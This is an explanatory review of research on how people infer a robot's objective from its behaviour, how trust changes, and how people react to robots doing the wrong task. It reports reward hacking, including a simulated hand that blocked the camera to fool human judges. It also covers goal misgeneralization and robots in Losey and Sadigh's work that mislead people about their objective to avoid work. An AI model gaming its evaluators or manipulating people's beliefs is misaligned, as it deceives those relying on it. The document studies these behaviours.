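# How people's trust and adaptation change when a robot's behaviour suggests a different objective

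## When does a robot's behaviour suggest an objective it was not given?

People who work alongside a robot rarely see its instructions, so they infer its objective from what it does. Researchers in human–robot interaction study whether people notice when this inferred objective differs from the one the robot was given, whether they still rely on the robot, and how they change their own behaviour around it.

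A robot's implied objective is the one an observer would infer from what it does. This can differ from its given objective, which is what somebody told or designed it to achieve. For example, hospital staff might give a delivery robot the objective of disturbing people as little as possible while it carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. If the robot keeps taking a short corridor full of people and beds instead of a longer one that is nearly empty, a nurse who repeatedly has to step aside will probably conclude that it is trying to save time. Saving time is then the robot's implied objective.

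Real hospitals have had similar problems. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) reviews fieldwork by Mutlu and Forlizzi, who found that staff welcomed a delivery robot in one unit and resented the same robot in another, depending on their workload and how much it interrupted them.

Robots now also take goals in ordinary language, such as "clean the kitchen" (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*). A person who makes a request like this leaves the robot to choose how to act, but still has unstated expectations, such as that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia.

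### Pursuing an objective and appearing to

The nurse in the corridor may be right or wrong about the robot. A robot may or may not pursue its given objective, and it may or may not appear to, which makes four combinations.

| | Appears to pursue the given objective | Appears to pursue something else |
|---|---|---|
| Does pursue it | Plain success: the robot takes the long corridor because few people use it | False alarm: the robot takes the crowded corridor because the long one runs past rooms where patients are asleep |
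| Does not pursue it | Hidden failure: the robot takes the long corridor only because the floor is smoother and it can drive faster there | Visible failure: the robot takes the crowded corridor because it is shorter |

The best-known false alarm came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke the game's conventions. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled that Go players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move, now known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals have since changed how they play.

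A simulated robot hand from 2017 is an example of a hidden failure. Its developers trained it by having people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one that looked closer to grasping an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand learned to block the camera's view of the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The people judging saw the scene from a single angle and could not tell that the hand was holding nothing. The developers fixed this failure by adding thick white lines to the picture as a cue to depth.

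### Where the mismatch comes from

Engineers often specify an objective through a numerical reward rather than in words. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can. If the reward is a poor measure of what the engineers want, the system can score well while doing the wrong thing, which researchers call reward hacking. In the standard example, OpenAI trained a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored, on average, 20 percent more than human players, as *AI Finds A Way* recounts.

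Pan and colleagues sorted bad rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, a division that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses. Any of these could put the delivery robot in the crowded corridor. In a misweighting error, its designers counted both speed and disturbance but gave speed too much weight. In an ontological error, they measured disturbance by the wrong thing, such as how often people press the emergency-stop button, when people have learned to jump aside instead. In a scope error, they measured the right thing, but only on the wards and not in the corridors.

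Calling a reward wrong requires a standard. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use the person's expectations. They write an expectation as a set of states, a comparison sign and a number *k* between 0 and 1, which together limit how often the robot may be in those states. The nurse's expectation that the robot is never in the crowded corridor would be written as the corridor states, an equals sign and *k* = 0. A person settles on a reward when every behaviour they think could result from it would meet their expectations, given how they believe the robot and the building work. The reward is misspecified if at least one behaviour that maximises it in the real building breaks an expectation.

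Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward function is both acceptable to the person and correct for the robot. For example, if a supervisor has confused a switch that leads to a safe outcome with one that leads to an unsafe outcome, any reward function they would approve makes the robot press the wrong switch. The fault in such cases lies in the person's mental model, which is their beliefs about what the robot is pursuing and how it will act.

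An agent can also learn the wrong objective when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. It had learned something like "go right", which training had never distinguished from "get the coin".

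They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its competence but pursues the wrong goal in conditions unlike those of its training. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new conditions, and its path τ must be more probable, on average, for something that optimises some reward than for something that optimises nothing, written as *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ). An agent that got stuck against a wall would fail the second condition and count as incompetent. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end", and the team favoured "go right" only after further experiments.

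Unlike in the boat example, nobody had written a bad reward. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes another such case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert. When a new expert visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, although it could observe that it was losing points. A delivery robot would go wrong in the same way if it had trained in a hospital where the short corridor happened to be the empty one. More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

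Current robots can still pursue a familiar objective instead of the one they are given. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The researchers left a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object, which the robot could see and reach. On real robots, two models picked up the original object in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials, and the requested one in 5.8% and 3.3%. An onlooker might think the robot had misheard. But simple classifiers could identify the requested object from the models' internal activity, so the models had encoded the instruction even though the familiar scene determined what the arm did. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in simulation. Removing the object that the robots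 had learned to handle in a scene raised average success on the new instruction from 20% to 40%. Neither study measured what people watching the robots would have thought.

Robots do sometimes misread instructions, though. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot models trained on data in which the word "red" always accompanied a downward movement. The models then moved down in response to the word even when the red object was at the top. Ambiguous wording can cause equally serious errors. "Disturb people as little as possible" might mean meeting the fewest people or spending the fewest minutes in corridors, and under the second reading the robot would take the short corridor.

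In other cases the robot considers the right things but weighs them differently from the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. Later the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

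Under their model, the robot could not have learned from the demonstrations whether the person cared about the laptop. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. θᵢ and βᵢ enter only as a product, so the demonstrations look the same however much the person cares when attention is near zero. The proposed remedy is for the robot to ask about the features that varied widely between demonstrations.

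Finally, a robot may seem to have a different objective even when it is working correctly. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that rightly changes course to avoid a collision but does not tell its operator. The operator sees it depart from the plan for no apparent reason and may take over the controls.

These causes can all look alike to someone watching the robot in a corridor. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, demonstrates this with a simulated agent that can earn points by falling into a pit. When the pit is worth 5 points, jumping in is a bad choice, but a poorly trained agent does it anyway. At 20 points, jumping in is the best choice, and a well-trained agent does it for that reason. The exercise's designers at first mistook the poorly trained agent for a case of reward hacking even though they had the reward function,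 and a nurse would have much less information.

### When trust ought to fall

Trust, in this literature, is a willingness to depend on the robot when something is at risk. It differs from perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's opinion of the robot's ability (can it do the task), benevolence (does it serve my interests) and integrity (does it keep to acceptable principles). Mayer and colleagues developed these three categories, and Kox and colleagues apply them to robots. An event that lowers perceived trustworthiness is a trust violation, even if the robot has done nothing wrong.

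Which part of trust suffers presumably depends on the objective the person infers. A nurse who thinks the robot cannot find the long corridor doubts its ability. One who thinks it serves the pharmacy's timetable at the ward's expense doubts its benevolence, and one who thinks it ignores the ward's rules when they are inconvenient doubts its integrity. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect trust to come under strain when robots make mistakes and when they "(appear to) pursue task priorities that conflict with the team's best interest". On their account, a robot can strain trust merely by appearing to have such priorities.

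The usual aim is trust calibration, meaning that a person trusts a robot as much as it deserves. People who trust a robot too much leave it unsupervised when it needs watching, while those who trust it too little monitor it needlessly, take over its work or refuse to use it. Kox and colleagues therefore treat a fall in perceived trustworthiness after errors as a logical and useful response.

So when the delivery robot takes the crowded corridor simply because it is shorter, staff should trust it less, but selectively. They can no longer leave the choice of route to it, but it may still be very good at arriving with the right medicines, just as the CoinRun agent was still very good at jumping over obstacles.

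When the robot is sparing the sleeping patients, the same loss of trust is a mistake about the robot. The nurse's doubt was still reasonable given what the nurse could see, and only more information would have corrected it. It is also debatable whether the robot deserved full trust in the first place. Webb and Hunt use a different set of components: capability, predictability and integrity. If predictability counts, a robot whose good decisions regularly baffle the people around it has a real shortcoming, and some loss of trust is fair. If the components are ability, benevolence and integrity, it is harder to say what the robot did wrong.

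A hidden failure should lower people's trust, but nothing they see gives them a reason to lower it. Sinha and colleagues count correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons as a form of misalignment, partly because it makes later failures hard to anticipate. Staff who see the robot take the long corridor every day have good evidence that it is considerate, but that evidence is misleading. They will find this out when somebody resurfaces the short corridor and the robot switches to it, much as researchers learned what the CoinRun agent was pursuing by moving the coin.

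## How do people work out what a robot is trying to achieve?

The nurse sees only a robot turning into the crowded corridor. To conclude that it is trying to save time, the nurse has to assume that it chooses actions that at least roughly serve its objective. The nurse can then ask which objective would make that turn a sensible choice. Psychologists call this inverse planning, because planning goes from an objective to actions and the observer works backwards.

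*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that onlookers missed, or she may just be acting erratically. Her movements fit all of these explanations, so an observer has to rely partly on prior beliefs about what people tend to want. In the study, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and said what each figure's goal was or where it would go next. Their answers fitted a mathematical model in which observers combine the movements they see with their prior beliefs, and do so fairly well.

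Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, applies the same model to people watching robots, assuming that people expect robots to be roughly rational too. Legible motion, in which a robot moves in a way that shows its goal early, is based on the same calculation.

### The calculation

Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent*, use a version that comes to this, where V is the value of an action under an objective:

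P(objective | action) ∝ P(objective) × exp(β × V(action, objective)) ÷ Σ exp(β × V(each available action, objective))

P(objective) is how likely the observer thought the objective was before seeing the robot act. V measures how well an action serves the objective, allowing for the action's drawbacks. The exponential turns these values into positive weights, so that better actions are more likely but poor ones remain possible. β is how reliably the observer expects the robot to choose the best action. At zero, the observer expects it to choose at random, and at high values, to choose the best action almost every time. Dividing by the sum over all available actions compares the action with its alternatives, which is necessary because an action is informative only by comparison. If a building has one corridor, for example, a robot reveals nothing about its objective by taking it. The observer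 then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the objectives add up to 1.

Suppose the nurse considers two objectives for the delivery robot and sets β at 1. The values below are negative because every trip takes time or disturbs somebody.

| Objective | Value of short corridor | Value of long corridor | Probability of taking the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be fast" | −2.0 | −3.5 | 0.82 |
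| "Disturb few people" | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The 0.82 is e^−2.0 ÷ (e^−2.0 + e^−3.5), or 0.135 ÷ 0.165. The 0.08 comes from the same calculation for the other objective, which gives 0.076 before rounding.

The hospital has told the nurse that the robot is meant to disturb few people, and the nurse starts out 90 percent sure that this is its objective. When the robot takes the short corridor, the weight for "be fast" is 0.10 × 0.82 = 0.082, and the weight for "disturb few people" is 0.90 × 0.076 = 0.068. The nurse's belief in "be fast" therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.082 ÷ (0.082 + 0.068), or about 0.55. After a second trip by the same route it reaches 0.93, so two trips are enough to overturn the nurse's initial belief.

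A robot in a hurry would still take the long corridor on 18 percent of trips, so taking it is weaker evidence of consideration than taking the short one is of hurry. With these values, the robot would have to take the long corridor three times to undo the effect of the two short trips on the nurse's belief.

The result also depends heavily on β. The first short trip raises belief in "be fast" to only 0.14 when β is 0.2, but to above 0.99 when β is 3. Someone who thinks robots are precise should therefore draw much stronger conclusions from one odd trip than someone who thinks they are clumsy.

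The nurse's inference depends just as much on what the nurse knows about the building. If the nurse knew that patients were asleep beside the long corridor, that route might be worth −4.0 under "disturb few people", and the same trip would raise belief in "be fast" only from 0.10 to 0.11. The observer in Baker and colleagues' mazes could not lack such knowledge, because their model assumed that the figure knew the whole maze and that the observer could see it too. They also describe earlier experiments in which infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could infer the third. Similarly, a nurse who was certain of the robot's objective could guess from its route that something was wrong with the long corridor.

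When people judge what another person wants, they also take relationships into account. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes experiments in which 481 and 237 participants judged how much somebody in a story wanted a food from that person's actions. Their judgements changed with how close the people in the story were. Staff might likewise interpret the same trip by a robot differently depending on whether they think of it as belonging to the ward or the pharmacy.

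There is some evidence that people act on inferences like these. Nakahashi and Yamada had 100 people play a game in which a person and a computer-controlled partner had to trap one of two moving targets from both sides. It was hard to tell which target they could catch. One version of the partner chose its route on the assumption that the player was making the calculation above, and took a detour if that made its target clearer. This version steered players towards the better target, and they still felt that they were making their own decisions.

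### Perhaps the robot is just faulty

So far the nurse has assumed that the robot is pursuing an objective. Suppose the nurse also considers that the robot might be faulty and pick a corridor at random. The nurse still gives "disturb few people" a probability of 0.90, but now gives "be fast" and "the robot is faulty" 0.05 each.

| What the nurse has seen | "Disturb few people" | "Be fast" | Faulty |
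|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor once | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Short corridor twice | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Short corridor three times | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Each corridor three times | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

After one trip, the nurse still slightly favours the given objective. The nurse's suspicion of a fault grows at first and then shrinks, because a faulty robot choosing at random would probably have taken the long corridor by the third trip. If the robot keeps switching between corridors, a fault becomes the best explanation.

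This depends on what the nurse thinks a faulty robot does. If the fault is a stuck route planner that always sends the robot down the short corridor, then after two trips the nurse should give the fault a probability of 0.56 and "be fast" only 0.38. More trips like these would never make "be fast" the more likely explanation, because a stuck planner would make them even more probable. The nurse would need to see the robot in different circumstances, such as when parked beds make the short corridor slower. Only a robot trying to be fast would then switch routes.

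People sometimes see robots as aimless. For *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues showed 34 people clips of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm learning their tasks. When asked how the robots made decisions, participants made 49 statements describing undirected behaviour, such as random movement or trial and error, 28 denying that the robots made decisions at all, and 155 describing choices based on past experience or expected results. Only four statements denied that the robots had a goal. This is weak evidence, because participants had already read a description of the robots' objectives, but it suggests that people can believe a robot has a goal while thinking its movements haphazard. The formula can represent this combination with a low β.

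In earlier interviews that Hilpert and colleagues held with nine people, one observer also thought that an agent crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of its reward. The formula can only select from the objectives that an observer thinks of, and these may include some that the designers never considered.

### Teaching people a car's objective

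If people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour, designers can try to choose behaviour that leads people to the right one. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, using a simulated self-driving car that deliberately traded off driving efficiently against keeping away from other cars. Participants had no stated objective to compare the driving with, so the study tests whether people can learn an objective, not whether they notice when behaviour doesn't match a stated one.

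The car's objective was a weighted sum of five features: distance from the other car, acceleration, changes in speed, turning and distance from its goal. The weights gave fairly little importance to keeping away from other cars. Much driving reveals nothing about such weights, since on an empty road an aggressive car and a cautious one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. The difference shows when the car needs to merge and another car is in the way, so it must either speed up and cut in front or brake and go behind. A program chose up to ten of 21,216 traffic situations, selecting those that should do most to convince a learner of the true weights.

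To pick them, the program needed a model of the learner. The simplest was exact inference, in which the learner rules out any set of weights for which the car's path was not the very best one. Under that model a single example was enough, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real people cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate models. These compared the path that the learner saw with the path that other weights would have produced, in one of three ways:

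- by how much reward each path earned
- by the physical distance between the paths
- by whether both followed the same strategy, such as merging in front

For the reward and distance measures, one version ruled out weights whose paths differed too much, and another only made those weights less likely. For the reward measure, this second version has essentially the same form as the formula for the delivery robot.

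The team recruited 191 people online and analysed data from the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen under one model, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. Their score rose with confidence in right answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones. This tests whether people can predict what the car will do, which they can do without being able to describe its objective.

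People learned best from examples chosen by the model that used physical distance and ruled out weights, doing significantly better than people taught under exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The models based on reward did worst, which counts against the formula, but the overall difference between the three measures was not quite significant (p = 0.07). People may judge a path by how it looks rather than by how much reward it would earn. Showing more examples made no difference.

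Even the best model did not significantly beat a set of eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that people departed from inverse planning. Those who had seen the car merge only in front of other cars tended to assume that it always did so, and they did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Someone inferring the car's weights should have learned something from either manoeuvre about when it would choose the other.

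The team then added examples so that people saw every strategy. With this change, the best model beat the random set (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons), but random examples that covered every strategy did not. The researchers suggest that people may first decide which strategy a car will follow and then think about its exact path.

Later work supports the idea that people think in broad patterns. In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people to watch a few moments of a robot's movement and predict what came next. A model that sorted the movement into a handful of types, such as "merging left", matched their predictions better than one that represented it on a continuous scale. However, people probably do not rely on broad patterns alone, because the strategy measure did not perform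 best in the driving study. Huang and colleagues point out that a car that merges close behind another gives a different impression from one that leaves a wide gap.

This kind of overgeneralising could easily produce a false alarm in a hospital. Suppose a nurse sees the delivery robot only at visiting time, when it takes the short corridor because the long one is busier. The nurse concludes that it always takes the short corridor. One remedy is to choose examples that contradict what people expect. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that estimates a learner's beliefs, works out what the learner would expect the robot to do, and selects demonstrations that differ from that expectation in informative ways.

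### Inferring what a person thinks of the robot

If a robot knew what people had concluded about it, it might be able to correct them. It could ask, but that interrupts their work. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people's movements could instead reveal their mental model of the robot. A second-order mental model is the robot's estimate of what a person believes about it. In the paper's example, people walk past a robot arm that is packing a box. Someone who is sure the arm will stay over the box may pass close by, while someone who thinks it might swing out will keep well clear.

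The method is inverse planning with the roles reversed. For each belief a person might have about the robot, the program works out how good each possible step would be for that person. It then finds the belief that makes the person's actual steps most likely.

In Brooks and Szafir's experiment, 102 people moved a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the character. Brooks and Szafir told participants which behaviour to expect and checked that they had understood, so they knew what each person believed. They used data from ten people to tune a program that guessed this belief, then tested it on the other 92. Its first guess was right 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The correct belief was among its top two guesses 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

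In most of its errors, the program confused either the two robots that were safe to walk past (the stationary one and the one heading for a fixed place) or the two that were not (the random one and the chasing one). A robot using this method could therefore notice that a nurse was keeping well away from it, but might not be able to tell whether the nurse thought it was malfunctioning or pursuing an objective of its own. Those two beliefs would call for different corrections. The method also assumed that a person's beliefs stayed the same throughout, whereas the nurse in the worked example changed theirs after two trips.

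In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) used such estimates to correct people. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner tracked what it knew and what the teacher seemed to think it knew. When the two differed, it displayed a message acknowledging what the teacher seemed to be teaching and naming another rule that was still possible. The 30 participants included in the analysis chose more informative cards after these messages than after messages from learners that did not model the teacher's beliefs. They also rated the feedback as more useful. However, they felt no more confident that they understood what the learner knew, and many could not tell the learners apart.

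### When the robot takes advantage of the observer

Inverse planning assumes that a robot acts to achieve its objective, not to impress whoever is watching. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how this assumption can go wrong. They call a person who makes it "trusting", a narrower use of the word than being willing to depend on the robot. In their work, the robot and the person have different priorities because each wants the other to do more of the work.

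Their main example is a robot and a person laying a table. In each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, up to a maximum of two. Each plate on the table is worth 1 point to both. The carrier loses θ*u*² points for carrying *u* plates in a turn, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person does not know the robot's θ and tries to infer it.

What the robot should do depends on how its designers model the person. Losey and Sadigh compare four models. The table gives the results for a person who starts out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot.

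| Model of the person | What the robot assumes | Plates carried (robot, person) | Points (robot, person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | The person already knows its objective | 4, 0 | 2.4, 4 |
| Persuadable | The person will believe any objective it chooses to convey | 0, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Rational | The person knows that it may be trying to influence them | 4, 0 | 2.4, 4 |
| Trusting | The person learns from its actions but does not suspect influence | 1, 2 | 2.8, 2 |

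The trusting person reasons soundly but from the false assumption that the robot is not trying to influence them. A robot gains 1 − θ points by carrying one plate and 2 − 4θ by carrying two, so two plates are better whenever θ is below ⅓. A robot that was not trying to influence anyone would therefore bring one plate only if θ were at least ⅓. When the robot brings one plate, the trusting person concludes that it finds carrying hard and fetches two more. The robot's θ is actually 0.2, and it could easily have carried those two plates itself. The person ends up with 2 points instead of 4.

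A rational person realises that a robot with θ as low as 1/7 might bring one plate to get out of work. If they already have good reason to think that the robot finds carrying easy, one plate does not change their mind, and the robot does best to carry everything. But this suspicion does not help a person who starts with no idea of θ. If they treat every value from 0 to 1.5 as equally likely, they estimate θ at 4/7 after seeing one plate, and they carry the plates.

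Suspicion may also have drawbacks. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models agents that know others are inferring their preferences, such as house buyers who feign disinterest to get a better price. Sellers who see through this ignore how interested buyers seem. A nurse who treated a robot's behaviour the same way would ignore it even when it accurately reflected the robot's objective.

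A robot can sometimes help a person by misleading them. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot began by pulling it the wrong way, which convinced the person that the robot's objective gave little weight to the goal and that they should take over. The pair did better overall as a result. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the wasted effort could make this strategy worse than the alternatives.

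Ten volunteers then tried a simple version, using a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum. In one condition the robot always helped. In the other it began by unbalancing the pendulum, because its objective was both to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved. People worked significantly more in the second condition, although the pendulum spent less time upright. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45.

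Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot had misled people about its objective. That is true of the pendulum, since the robot's objective did include keeping it upright, but for those scores participants were also asked whether the robot's objective differed from their own. In a sense it did, because the robot was also trying to make them do more of the work. Participants rated their understanding of the robot's objective at 5.05 when it unbalanced the pendulum and 5.45 when it did not, a difference too small to be significant with ten people. When it unbalanced the pendulum, they largely misjudged its objective but were not much less sure that they understood it.

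## Do people notice when a robot does the wrong task?

The nurse could see which corridor the robot took and knew which one it was supposed to take. People often have less information than this. A robot can pick up the wrong object so smoothly that anyone who is not watching closely, or does not know its exact instructions, sees nothing wrong.

Current robots often carry out the wrong task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on 381 versions of tasks it had learned, altered to expose its weaknesses. In 52 percent of trials the simulated robot carried out the original task anyway, and in 15 percent it carried out a different task from its training. Only 4 percent ended without any coherent movement. In one trial, the robot was told to put a plate on a cabinet but cleanly grasped a bowl and put it there instead.

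To find out how people react to errors like these, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared them with more obvious failures. They used three categories from research on human error:

- **Slip:** the plan is right, but the robot fails to carry it out physically.
- **Lapse:** the robot starts with the right plan but loses it on the way, and spends a long time making no progress.
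- **Mistake:** the plan itself is wrong, so the robot handles the wrong object or takes the right one to the wrong place.

Of these, only a mistake looks like the pursuit of a different objective.

### Betting on the robot

The online study had 326 participants, and the team registered its hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic water bottle in the trash. A person was steering the arm by remote control, but the researchers did not mention this.

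Each participant first saw one of eleven videos. In five of them the robot failed:

- it pushed the bottle with a closed gripper (slip)
- it reached for the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and went back to its resting position (lapse)
- it threw away a reusable thermos (mistake)
- it threw away a stapler (mistake)
- it put a marker pen in a mug (mistake)

Another five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and the last showed a success alone. Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

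Participants started with $10. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or the toss of a fair coin, and lost the money if their choice failed. Someone trying to keep the most money would bet on the robot only if they thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Participants also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, giving a score from −5 to +5. A person who bet on the robot with a confidence of 3, and then on the coin with a confidence of 2, would go from +3 to −2, a change of −5.

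The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

| What the robot did | Video ended with the failure | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Marker in the mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

People lost the most confidence in a robot that fumbled or froze. They lost less in one that smoothly did the wrong thing, and on average they lost no confidence in one that threw away someone's thermos.

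Many participants did not notice that the robot had done the wrong task. Before they learned the result of their first bet, they answered questions about the video as a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the researchers had varied. Of those who saw only the thermos go into the trash, 42 percent said that the robot had succeeded, although the plastic bottle was still on the table. Some may not have looked closely, and others may have thought that the bet was about the thermos, because it mentioned only "the water bottle".

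Only 19 of the 326 participants disagreed with Violette and colleagues about whether the robot had succeeded, which the researchers consider too few to affect the findings much. But about 11 of those 19 were among the 26 people who saw the thermos video, so the average for that video combines people who forgave the error with people who saw no error.

Even people who noticed a failure did not always identify it correctly. Some who had watched the robot freeze or take the wrong object said it had trouble physically moving the bottle. Others thought the robot in the marker video had disobeyed, not that it was incapable. Inverse planning may explain why. Putting a marker in a mug is a sensible way to tidy a desk, so it looks like an objective in its own right. Few people would want a robot to throw away a stapler, so it is easier to attribute that error to bad eyesight.

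### How strong is the evidence?

A test of all five failures together gave p = 0.034, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time if the type of failure did not matter. The team had planned three tests, and because each additional test increases the chance of a fluke, they corrected for this. The corrected p-value was 0.068, above their 0.05 threshold for strong evidence, so they describe the evidence for a difference as weak.

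The order of the individual failures is even less certain. Each average has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9, so the gap of 1.72 between the slip and the marker has a standard error of about 1.2 and could easily be due to chance. The gap of 3.59 between the slip and the thermos is nearly three times its standard error, but it depends on the thermos video, which many people misread. The original plan included only one mistake, the thermos. The researchers added the stapler and the marker when they saw how many people thought the robot had succeeded in the thermos video.

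Earlier in-person experiments found no such order. In *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, Flook, Shrinah and colleagues had 100 people assemble a toy while a robot told them what to do. For some, the robot knocked parts off the table. For others, it gave a wrong instruction at the start, which left them unable to finish without help. People who experienced an error trusted the robot less than those who did not, but the type of error made no significant difference (p = 0.63). A second experiment, with 60 people, compared a robot that knocked over a pile of objects with one that mistook the experimenter's gender. How close people were willing to be to the robot did not differ significantly between the two. Perhaps wrong decisions harmed trust relatively more in the first experiment because participants had to deal with the consequences, whereas people watching a video do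 not.

### Why might some mistakes matter less?

Violette and colleagues offer three explanations for why people reacted differently to different mistakes. People may be more forgiving when the wrong object resembles the right one, as a thermos resembles a bottle. They may care more about the destination than the object, in which case throwing away a stapler is better than putting a marker in a mug. Or they may divide the task into picking something up and putting it down, and give the robot partial credit for putting something in the right place.

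The first explanation fits the difference between the thermos and the stapler but doesn't obviously explain why the marker did worse than the stapler. The other two fit the marker but predict no difference between the thermos and the stapler. Those two also make the same predictions for all three videos, so the study can't distinguish between them. A video in which the robot took the bottle to the wrong place would help, because the robot would earn partial credit for picking up the right object but none for the destination. The differences between the three mistakes could also be due to chance, since the largest, between the thermos and the marker, is only about one and a half times its standard error.

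Participants' comments do support the general idea of partial credit. One who had seen the robot put the stapler in the trash wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." This doubt is reasonable, because the robot had shown that it could grip an object, carry it and let go in the right place, but not that it could follow the instruction. The same doubt would be well founded for a robot like the one that Chen and colleagues tested.

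### What the bets leave out

The bets measure whether people expect the robot to succeed, not whether they think it shares their aims. Suppose a nurse thinks the delivery robot can take the long corridor but will choose a shorter route to save time. The nurse would do better to bet on the coin than on the robot taking the long corridor, just as if the robot couldn't steer. A low score could reflect doubts about ability, benevolence or integrity. To separate these, researchers would need to ask different questions, or run an experiment in which some people see the robot make an error and others see it make an apparent choice.

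Participants also could not intervene. Someone standing at the table might have stopped the robot as soon as it reached for the stapler. As Violette and colleagues note, stopping it would have prevented it from correcting itself, so people who step in early may see fewer recoveries than those who only watch.

Trust recovered quickly within the study. After the two final videos, 95 percent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Among those whose first video ended in failure, the share who gave past success as a reason for betting on the robot rose from 3 to 62 percent. One wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved".

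People whose first video had ended in failure still finished with a lower average score than everyone else (3.88 versus 4.58, p < 0.001). This may be a lasting effect of the failure, but these people had also seen the robot put the bottle in the trash only twice, while the others had seen it do so three times.

When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the type of failure made no detectable difference (p = 0.543). The failures may still have done harm. The change was only +0.23 after a slip followed by a success, compared with +1.31 after a success alone, and groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

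### When should a robot admit that it has failed?

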